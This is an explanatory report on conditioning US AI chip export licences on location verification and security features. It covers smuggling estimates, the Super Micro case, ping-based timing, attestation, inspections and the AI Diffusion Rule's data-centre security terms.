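# Conditioning US AI chip export licences on location verification and security features

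## What is an export licence condition, and why tie one to chip features?

An export licence condition is a term that an exporter or buyer must meet before the US government approves an export, or must keep meeting for the export to stay lawful. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls and issues the licences. Its conditions on chip sales mostly concern the deal and the buyer, such as who is buying, how many chips they are buying, and who else may log in to them. Several proposals would also make approval depend on whether the chip itself can show where it is or that someone has tampered with it.

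The reason to tie a licence condition to chip features is diversion, which means moving an exported chip to a place, user or use that its export authorisation does not allow. Diversion ordinarily costs a chipmaker little, because somebody has still paid for the chip. Chipmakers therefore have no obvious commercial reason to build a feature that exposes diversion unless the government gives them one.

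### Which chips need a licence

US export law covers shipments out of the country, later shipments from one foreign country to another ("reexports") and transfers within a foreign country. The control list classifies AI chips as 3A090 and computers containing them as 4A090. "Covered chip" here means either.

The test for a covered chip is mostly arithmetic. Under the text of 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a data-centre chip falls into the top category if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. It also does so at a TPP of 1,600 if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, reaches 5.92. The density test catches small chips that a buyer could simply install in larger numbers. The formula is:

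TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can, at its peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each of these steps as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

The server version of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a unit for measuring computing power, is rated at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure already includes the doubling, so the chip's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the hardware skips some of the zeros, but the rule counts only the dense rate. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about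 36,000.

Whether a covered chip needs a licence depends on where it is going and who is buying. Sales to China and other destinations on the US lists of countries of concern need one. So do sales to any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer is located. This last requirement dates from November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) after exporters asked whether it still applied. A sale of H100s to a Japanese company for its own use in Japan needs no licence, and BIS cannot attach a licence condition to a sale that doesn't need one.

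### Licences, exceptions and validated end users

An individual licence is permission for a particular transaction. The exporter applies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies review the application, either case by case or under a "presumption of denial", which means that refusal is the default. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200, from presumed denial to case-by-case review for sales to China, on conditions that the exporter must certify are met. An independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The company's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped of that product to American customers. The buyer must screen its remote users, and the application must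 describe the buyer's physical security.

A licence exception is a standing permission to export without applying for a licence. The exporter decides for itself whether the sale fits the terms (some exceptions also require notice to BIS). For example, one pair of exceptions covers chips above the 4,800 threshold that their makers did not design or market for data centres, which in practice means the most powerful gaming cards.

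Validated end user (VEU) status lets a company that the US government has vetted in advance receive controlled items without a separate licence for each shipment. The vetting is slow and the terms can be burdensome, but a cloud company that expects to buy chips every quarter for years might well prefer VEU status to applying for repeated licences.

### Where a chip drops out of sight

Nvidia designs the H100 in California, and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes it. The finished chip may never enter the United States on its way to a customer, but US law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rule. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor* describes the 2022 version of the rule, under which an item made abroad falls under US control if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a plant that depends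 on them.

A foundry or packaging company must presume that any advanced logic chip it ships is a covered data-centre chip, unless it has a datasheet from an approved or authorised designer or the chip's transistor count is below a set limit. In the basic case, that limit is 30 billion.

Then the chip goes to a server maker such as Super Micro or Dell, which typically mounts eight of them in one machine. The machine may pass through a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data centre. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out in an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that each of these transactions is an opportunity for smuggling. After each one, the previous seller also knows little about who has the chip. Nvidia knows its server makers and many of its large customers, but a reseller's customer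 may be only a name on an order form. The legal exporter, which needs the licence, is often the server maker or distributor rather than the chip designer, so the company applying for the licence may not be the one that would have to engineer a location feature.

The legal duty still applies after every resale, but BIS mostly cannot track the chips that far. According to Feldgoise, it relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, company disclosures and overseas site checks. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that there is "no reliable way" for the bureau to know where chips end up after the first export. Limited funding is part of the problem. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security,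 estimates that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases totalled about $140 million, more than double what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year.

Inspections also have limits. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 chips, large enough to require a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) nonetheless lists all 2,400 among the chips allegedly diverted to China.

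### How many chips reach China

Tavenner cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That is close to the median estimate of 466,000 from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Epoch AI's headline number is larger, at 660,000 "H100-equivalents", because it weights each chip by its 8-bit speed, and a B200 counts as more than two H100s. On that measure, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

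Nobody has counted these chips, so Epoch AI combined two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on diversion cases. That estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowered this figure to account for allegations that may be false or overstated and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The other estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling export-controlled chips is legal and sellers advertise. It multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (204 to 12,000), adds an allowance for buyers who bypass vendors, and gives a total of 700,000.

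Much of the uncertainty comes from the adjustment for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, a figure based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60. Halving the assumed detection rate would double the diversion estimate. The estimate also relies heavily on two cases, Super Micro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, which account for about 252,000 of the 282,000.

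CNAS had earlier estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. It simulated two routes, one in which shell companies buy small lots from resellers and one in which smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk and send part of the purchase on to China. Its authors also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they called those data patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch AI sets its own chip counts beside those of CNAS and of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy:

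| Median chips smuggled (90% range) | 2024 | 2024 and 2025 together |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | no estimate |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS's figure | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) |

The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence because they aren't independent. ChinaTalk projected its 2025 figure from CNAS's estimate for 2024, and Epoch AI took the vendor numbers in its resale model from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS work would affect all three. Still, the total is unlikely to be trivial, since even the bottom of Epoch AI's range is more than 200,000 chips.

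The largest single case became public on 19 March 2026, when US prosecutors unsealed charges against three people linked to Super Micro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw. The company was not a defendant (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*). eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes the alleged route. A Southeast Asian front company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repackaged them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

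On paper, all of those sales went to a Southeast Asian customer. Prosecutors say that Company-1 could not have stored or used the quantities it was buying, which is the kind of fact a check on the chips' location would have revealed. They give a value for only part of what reached China, $510 million of servers in April and May 2025, but most of Company-1's orders went there, according to the indictment. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

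Restricted chips also reach China by smaller routes. C4ADS, a Washington research group that works from public records, traced three of them in *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026). Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of larger contracts. Fifty shipments worth about $13.4 million passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These figures are much smaller than those in the Super Micro case, but Kondi says they almost certainly understate the trade because they include only chips that the documents mention by name.

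The third route runs through Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware and whose ultimate owners, Kondi found, may have ties to China. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, may be in China or in a warehouse, or the counts may be wrong. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them were smuggled.

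### Three ways to tie approval to a feature

A feature that reports a chip's location would help settle cases like Megaspeed's. The government could use export approval in three ways to get such a feature adopted, and each would distribute the costs and benefits differently.

One kind of condition is a gate, which bars the export of chips that lack a required feature. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, is an example. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the version introduced in 2025 would require covered chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before they could be exported. A chipmaker that didn't comply would lose its whole foreign market in covered chips, which is about as strong an incentive as a government can create. But the chipmaker gains nothing by exceeding the requirement, so its incentive is to meet it at the lowest cost. CNAS suggested a gate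 that needs no new law, in which BIS would use ordinary licensing to make foreign owners prove periodically that their chips are not in China.

A reward would leave exports without the feature legal and offer faster or wider approval to chips that have it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, makes the related argument that BIS must now choose between broad restrictions and large-scale diversion, and that verification would let it approve more sales. This assumes that BIS would use verification to approve more sales. A reward also has no effect where the buyer needs no licence, but more buyers now need one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, covered chips need a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American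 or has an American parent and the exporter files reports. A Malaysian-owned cloud company that could buy these chips without a licence in October must now wait for approval, so BIS can offer its supplier faster approval for chips with the feature.

The remaining form of condition puts a duty on the buyer. The data centre must meet security terms but can largely choose how. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 worked this way for approved data centres, though BIS never enforced it, and the buyer screening in the H200 policy is a lighter version. The chipmaker pays nothing directly. It has a reason to add a feature only if customers find that a chip that can prove its location is a cheaper way to comply than guards, audits and paperwork, and will pay more for such chips or buy more of them.

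To decide whether the feature is worth building, a chipmaker would compare the engineering cost with the exports it would otherwise lose under a gate, the extra or earlier sales it would gain under a reward, or the money its customers would save under a duty on the buyer. Each of these could be large or close to zero, depending on how BIS writes the terms and how buyers react.

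## How can a chip's location and integrity be checked after export?

Most proposals for checking an exported chip rely on the chip responding to a message over the internet. Ping-based location verification times the response, which gives a maximum distance between the chip and a trusted server. Attestation, a statement cryptographically signed by the chip, proves the chip's identity and the state of its software. Tamper-evident features leave a detectable sign if someone opens or alters the device. The older alternative is in-person inspection.

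### Timing a chip's reply

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out the timing method for AI chips in 2024 in *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It depends on "landmarks", which are trusted servers in known places. One check works like this:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends back the signature.
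3. The landmark checks the signature against its record for that chip and notes how long the reply took.
4. The landmark converts the time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is new each time, an old reply is useless. The signature is necessary because any computer can answer an ordinary ping.

The conversion in the last step uses the speed of light, which is about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about two-thirds of that, or 200 km per millisecond, in glass fibre. The message has to cover the distance twice. If d is the distance in kilometres and t is the round-trip time in milliseconds, then:

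2d ≤ 200 × t, so d ≤ 100 × t

A chip that replies in 1 millisecond is therefore at most 100 km away. The measured time includes the time the chip takes to produce its signature, which loosens the limit but doesn't invalidate it. To avoid assumptions about the cable, a verifier could use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives a limit of 150 km per millisecond of round trip.

Suppose a company buys chips for a data centre in Singapore, and one of them replies to a landmark server there in 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 200 km of the server. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. But it could be in neighbouring Johor, Malaysia, or on the Indonesian island of Batam. This is precise enough for a regulator worried about smuggling to China, but not for enforcing a licence that names a particular building.

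IAPS distinguishes between showing that a chip is not in a restricted country and locating any chip anywhere in the world. It calls the first, narrower task the "anti-smuggling" problem, and recommended adding a solution to chips as soon as possible. The second is harder, and IAPS said that several issues still needed work.

A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less than a fast one. If the same chip took 40 milliseconds to answer, it could be anywhere within 4,000 km, a circle that includes both Singapore and Hong Kong. The chip might have moved, the network might have been busy, or someone might have held the reply back. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" for this reason. A fast reply can clear a chip, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate. According to AI Frontiers, deliberate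 delay would tend to make the area where the chip could be suspiciously wide, perhaps the whole globe, which could alert a regulator.

With several landmarks, each reply gives a circle on the map, and the chip must be inside all of them. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and a network covering only the countries around likely smuggling routes could be smaller. The operator could rent space on cloud companies' servers instead of building its own.

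*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers issue the firmware update and set up the landmarks. BIS would periodically ask exporters or chip owners to run a check. A rudimentary version already exists for Nvidia's H100.

### How precise the answer is

Real networks are slower than the formula assumes because cables rarely follow a straight line and routers hold messages in queues. Every extra millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the distance limit. IAPS puts the precision of timing methods at about 10 km to 1,000 km, compared with 3 to 100 metres in most cases for GPS.

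Alpay and Alpay, two researchers in Turkey, tested location checks based on message timing on rented cloud machines in 2026. In a first test, they timed messages between 30 public servers and a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia. The shortest round trip took about 32 milliseconds, which placed the machine within 3,168 km of a server. That was enough to reject nine of 11 false locations, including New York and Mumbai, but not Reykjavik. To choose between Reykjavik and Sofia, they needed other evidence, such as which company's network the machine was on.

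They got much better results by measuring from many more places. For a machine with a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, they used 169 probes from RIPE Atlas, a public network of small measuring devices. They discarded one probe because it reported a time that was physically impossible for its registered location. The nearest remaining probe got an answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which meant the machine was at most 79 km away. Together, the 168 remaining probes placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre where its operator said it was, and ruled out all 11 false locations.

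Even with 167 landmarks, the same method placed an older V100 only within 270 km of its stated site. It was less precise because the nearest useful landmark limited the chip's distance to 298 km instead of 79 km. Adding landmarks on other continents would have made little difference. A verification network for Southeast Asia would need landmarks close to the region's data centres.

Alpay and Alpay timed the network path to the host machine, not a signature from the chip, so their results are evidence only about the timing half of the method.

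Researchers at Georgetown's CSET reportedly put the accuracy of ping-based verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. The figure comes from Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took it from a Tech Times account of CSET's work. It is plausible given the 44 km measurement. By the formula, that accuracy would require a round trip of roughly a third of a millisecond, and few chips will have a landmark that close. Central Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are less than 20 miles apart, so even at its best the method could not reliably tell an approved data centre in one from an unapproved one in the other.

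### Proving which chip replied

A fast reply is useful only if it comes from the right chip, and attestation is the usual way to confirm that. The chip contains a secret key and a small protected component called a root of trust. As the chip starts up, it "measures" its firmware by computing a short code that would change if the firmware had been altered. It then signs a report of these measurements with the secret key. Nvidia runs a service that checks this report, and a similar one from the server's main processor, against a list of known-good values.

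A valid attestation report shows that a genuine chip with a particular identity started up with the firmware its maker intended, but not where the chip is. Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at start-up, but a location check has to be repeated because the regulator wants to know whether the chip has moved.

Nvidia developed the feature for confidential computing, which lets customers keep their data private even from the company whose machines they rent. Nvidia added the necessary parts over several generations. The Volta chips of 2017 could check that their firmware was authentic. Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, a way to revoke old versions and some protection against physical interference. Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, was the first to have a root of trust on the chip and an attestable start-up process.

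This history largely determines which chips can get location verification through an update. According to AI Frontiers, the chips already have the hardware to communicate with landmarks, so Nvidia would only need to issue new firmware. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former firmware engineer at Intel, said he did not think this would be much work. An update seems to be enough for Hopper and later chips. It would not be enough for the A100, an Ampere chip whose TPP of 4,992 is just over the 4,800 threshold, because new firmware can't give it a root of trust. A separate security module on the server could hold a key, but that would identify the server and not the chip inside it.

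Nvidia limits its own location-checking software to chips newer than Hopper. TechInformed reports that the company planned to offer location checks first on Blackwell, which has stronger attestation than Hopper or Ampere. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the resulting software, Fleet Intelligence, will be mandatory for cloud operators outside the United States. Voltgrid News says that Nvidia supports attestation only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. But Intel (2026) lists both the H100, a Hopper chip, and the B200, a Blackwell chip, as supported by its own attestation service. Both can be true if Nvidia's limit applies to Fleet Intelligence and not to attestation in general. In that case, the H100 and H200 could support signed location checks, but Nvidia doesn't currently offer them.

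Attestation on the H100 appears to work in ordinary conditions. In 2025 the security company CENSUS tested it on early-access Google Cloud machines that paired H100s with Intel processors, and the core steps performed as expected. But attestation is harder to secure when a smuggler or a smuggler's customer has the chip in hand than when it sits in a cloud company's data centre. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design confidential computing to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. An attacker who obtained a chip's key could have another device answer in the chip's place.

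Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by its physical quirks instead, since no two chips leave the factory exactly alike. Their program makes the parts of a chip try to update a shared counter at the same time, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. The manufacturer would record each chip's results for many starting numbers before sale, and a landmark could later request the result for one of them.

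Tee and Happel tried the program on 24 rented H200s, running it ten times on each chip for each of two starting numbers. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match of two runs raised this to 100 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100. Alpay and Alpay also report perfect identification with a different kind of fingerprint, but they had the easier task of telling apart two different models of chip. The H200 result is stronger evidence, though 24 chips are far fewer than the hundreds of thousands a real system would have to distinguish. Tee and Happel also did not establish that the fingerprint survives shipping, ageing or changes in temperature.

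Speed is a more serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for light to travel through fibre to the other side of the world and back many times. The landmark would have to subtract the computing time to find the travel time. If the computing time varied by 1 per cent, or 29 milliseconds, the distance limit would shift by 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Hong Kong. Placing a chip within 100 km would require a figure for the computing time that is accurate to about one part in 3,000. For now, the fingerprint looks more useful as an occasional check on a chip's identity than as part of the timed reply.

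### Signs of tampering

Attestation already reveals software tampering, because altered firmware produces different measurements. It would not necessarily reveal that someone had opened the server or physically tampered with the chip.

Physical tamper evidence can be as simple as a seal on the server's case. A seal requires no change to the chip, but someone has to inspect it in person. Avellar and Grunewald cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps some of its surveillance cameras in containers that would reveal tampering.

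A sensor can make tampering detectable remotely. In some payment terminals and bank security modules, a mesh of fine wires surrounds the sensitive parts, and the device erases its secret keys if anyone breaks the mesh. An AI chip with such a sensor could no longer sign a landmark's messages after someone had opened it, so it would fail the check. A firmware update can't add this sensor. The chipmaker would have to redesign the package, or the server maker would have to build an enclosure around it, and either would need to leave room for cooling and for the chip's many power and data connections. None of the features that Nvidia lists for its chips from Volta to Hopper is a sensor of this kind. The protection against physical interference in Turing and Ampere makes tampering harder but doesn't reveal it.

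The wider chip industry offers some partial substitutes. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an Infineon executive says that his company installs a key in each chip at the factory, which the customer uses on delivery to confirm the chip's origin and check that nobody has left anything unwanted in its memory. This protects an honest customer from a dishonest supplier, but it does little for export enforcement, where the customer may be dishonest.

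Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told the same magazine about a system in which neighbouring machines regularly check that the others are still there. It would detect the removal of a few servers from a cluster, but not the relocation of the whole cluster.

### Inspections and the other methods

In October 2026, CSET published a review of five categories of location verification: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, ping-based verification and "topology-based" methods, which estimate a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner that an effective method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based verification met all four criteria. All the others fell short on security, and some also fell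 short on verifiability or accuracy.

Avellar and Grunewald rated several of the same methods for effectiveness, and their ratings differ from CSET's results in one place:

| Method | Meets CSET's four criteria | Effectiveness rating from Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | High |
| Mail-in inspection | No | High |
| Video inspection | No | Medium |
| Inventory management tools | No | Not rated |
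| GPS | No | Not rated |
| Topology-based | No | Not rated |
| Ping-based | Yes | High |

GPS is by far the most precise geolocation method, but it can't reliably verify a chip's location. The chip works out its own position and reports it, so it can be fooled by false GPS signals, which are cheap to produce. Satellite signals also often don't reach the inside of a data centre. IAPS thought that GPS and topology-based methods would be enough for a company that was very worried about getting caught, but not for one with a moderate or strong reason to cheat.

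Video has a similar weakness, since the inspector sees only what the camera sends. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the inspector give staff unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code, to make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated feed.

The disagreement is about mail-in inspection. In Avellar and Grunewald's version, BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This should not disrupt a data centre much, because data centres already replace some chips each year. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where about 0.45 per cent were replaced each year.

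A modest number of requests could catch large-scale diversion. If a tenth of a buyer's chips were missing, 20 random requests would have about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one missing chip. If only one chip in a hundred were missing, the chance would fall to 18 per cent, and BIS would need about 230 requests to raise it to 90 per cent.

A mail-in inspection works only if the chip that arrives is the one BIS asked for. Avellar and Grunewald accept that embassy staff would have to recognise altered or substituted chips. When discussing site inspections, they say attestation from a powered-on chip is stronger proof than a serial number. Adding attestation to mail-in inspections might address part of CSET's security objection.

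Physical inspection has the same weakness when the inspector relies on labels. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the smugglers set out non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check people's credentials against a list sent in advance and confirm that the equipment runs. Asking a random sample of machines for a signed report would have exposed the replicas, because a machine that doesn't run can't produce one.

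An inspector also needs to know what should be in the building. BIS has licence applications and export filings, but these show what a buyer has received over time, not what it holds today. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could require buyers to keep inventory records. Even without such records, an inspector would learn something useful from finding only a small server room at the address of a company that bought thousands of chips.

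CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets its four criteria. It considers ping-based verification the most viable method, and its cost simulation supports this. Inspections would be a supplement, used especially to follow up on suspicious results. Avellar and Grunewald propose much the same arrangement. Pings from a landmark server can check every chip in a data centre many times a year, rather than only a sample on the day an inspector visits.

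### Silent chips, remote users and false answers

Ping-based verification can locate a chip only when the chip has power and a network connection, so it can't locate chips in transit or in a warehouse. This is a large gap because diversion often happens before anyone installs the chips. Pings could not have tracked the unmarked boxes that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, but they could have shown that thousands of servers had never come online where they were supposed to.

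A missing reply also doesn't show where a chip is, because a landmark gets no reply from either a chip in storage or a chip in China whose owner has blocked the messages. Pings could have located Megaspeed's unaccounted-for chips only if the company had plugged them in. A licence condition could make the buyer responsible for showing where its chips are by requiring each one to respond within a set period. BIS would then need a register of chips and owners, which IAPS recommends, to identify the chips that hadn't responded.

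Knowing exactly where a chip is does not identify who is using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server that could be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. If a Chinese company rents time on that server, the chip is still where its licence requires it to be. Tao Burga told AI Frontiers that a timing check would not show what the customer is doing with the chip. He was offering reassurance about privacy, but the same limit means that location verification can't enforce the new US rules on remote access, which depend on cloud companies knowing their customers.

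A capable adversary may also be able to falsify the results by interfering with the timing, the chip's identity or the landmarks. IAPS acknowledges this but expects that the system would deter most adversaries, and that a chip register would make large-scale cheating impractical for most non-state ones. This is less reassuring if Chinese buyers could get substantial help from their government, and it is hard to know from outside how much they could get. CSET has the more modest goal of giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive, which the system could achieve even if some smugglers can beat it.

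Burga also distinguishes verification from geofencing, which makes a chip slow down or stop working outside an approved area. He told Semiconductor Engineering that verification gives attackers no real new opening, whereas a remote shutdown mechanism could. A false reading under verification leads to an inquiry, but under geofencing it could shut down a legitimate customer's data centre.

There is little public evidence of how well these methods withstand deliberate attack. Alpay and Alpay, Tee and Happel, and CENSUS all tested whether their systems worked, but did not report serious attempts to defeat them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to fill part of this gap. Lucid would build the system, and a government-funded institute would attack it using a test plan Lucid had not seen. To pass, the system would have to detect an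 unauthorised change in the chips' location. Lucid says the results will be public even if negative.

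## What did the AI Diffusion Rule ask of data centres?

Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, data-centre companies that met a long list of security terms could install far more covered chips in most countries than ordinary licences would allow. The terms applied to the companies that owned the chips or ran the buildings, and none required a feature in the chip itself. In May 2025, eight months before the main security terms were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

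### The 2024 programme for trusted data centres

The rule expanded a programme that BIS had started in October 2024. Until then, validated end user (VEU) status was available only for sites in China and India. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) then opened it to data centres in other countries where covered chips already needed a licence, except those under a US arms embargo. The United Arab Emirates was one of the countries that qualified.

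Either the data centre or its supplier could apply. The application had to list the data centre's current and potential customers and disclose any dealings with organisations on US blacklists. It also had to describe the site's guards and access rules, its cybersecurity plan, and how much computing power each intended use required. The host country's government had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe there. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy then decided on the application.

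Approval applied to the chips covered by the rule and to almost anything else on the control list that the data centre needed. In return, the data centre had to keep the chips at its own approved sites and let US officials inspect them. Twice a year it had to report its inventory, its customers and what they were using the computing power for. BIS could add conditions to suit the risk in each case, and could suspend or revoke the approval.

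BIS expected only ten applications to the programme. At the time, most of the world could buy covered chips without a licence, so few companies had a reason to be vetted. The Diffusion Rule gave many more companies a reason to apply.

### How much computing power could go where

The Diffusion Rule required a licence, with exceptions, to send the most powerful data-centre chips anywhere in the world. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas (2025) contrasts this with the earlier controls, which applied to China and a small number of other countries.

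The AI Diffusion Rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), divided the world into three groups. Buyers based in 18 allied countries, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could use a licence exception after signing a one-time certificate. China and other countries under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. All other countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, had a cap.

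A company in a capped country could get chips in several ways, each with its own limit. The rule gives these limits in total processing performance (TPP), and the last column converts them into H100s at about 15,800 each:

| Route | Limit in the rule | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, under a licence exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, all buyers in a country together | 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 |
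| National VEU, one company in one country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal VEU, one company worldwide | 25% of its computing power outside the US and allied countries, and 7% in any one such country | Depends on the company |

A government could as much as double its country's cap by giving the United States security assurances.

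National VEU status was open to companies from any country not under an arms embargo, but they had to apply separately for each country where they wanted to build. Universal VEU status needed only one application and was reserved for companies from the United States and the 18 allies. A company with universal status could put up to 25% of its computing power in capped countries, with at most 7% in any one. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

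These limits made VEU status valuable. By 2027, a single national VEU could have held more than six times as much computing power as ordinary licences allowed for the whole country, and its chips didn't count towards the country's cap. A cloud company planning a large data centre in Malaysia would have had little choice but to apply for that status or rent from a company that had it.

### The security terms and who would have paid

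BIS set out the terms in 19 numbered guidelines. The company that owned the chips was the applicant and was responsible for meeting all 19. If another company ran the data centre, that company needed VEU status too. The rule assigned duties but left the costs to private contracts, so the last column below is inferred from who would have had to do the work.

| Term | What the guidelines required | Who would mainly have paid |
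|---|---|---|
| Physical security | No windows in server areas, and either round-the-clock patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response | Data-centre operator |
| Cybersecurity | Controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for ordinary cloud services, with a yearly outside audit | Operator and cloud company |
| Protection of AI models | Dedicated storage for the most advanced models, and limits on how fast data could leave | Cloud company |
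| Personnel | Background checks, exclusion of people who had worked for the Chinese state or military, and a programme to detect insider threats | Operator and cloud company |
| Inventory and reporting | A count of chips at each site every six months, including lost, damaged and resold ones, and records kept for five years | Cloud company, as chip owner |
| Shipping | A security plan agreed with the chip supplier, inspection on arrival, and a report of any loss within 30 days | Cloud company, with some work for the supplier |
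| Tampering | Hardware and software to "detect and defeat tampering" | Operator or cloud company |
| Government checks | Access for BIS to records and sites | Operator and cloud company, with BIS paying its inspectors |

If the cloud company owned its buildings, it would have paid for nearly everything in the table. A company that already sold FedRAMP High services to US agencies would have had less to do, though its foreign sites might still have needed work. A Malaysian company that had never dealt with the US government would have had to learn the standard, change its buildings and hire an accredited auditor.

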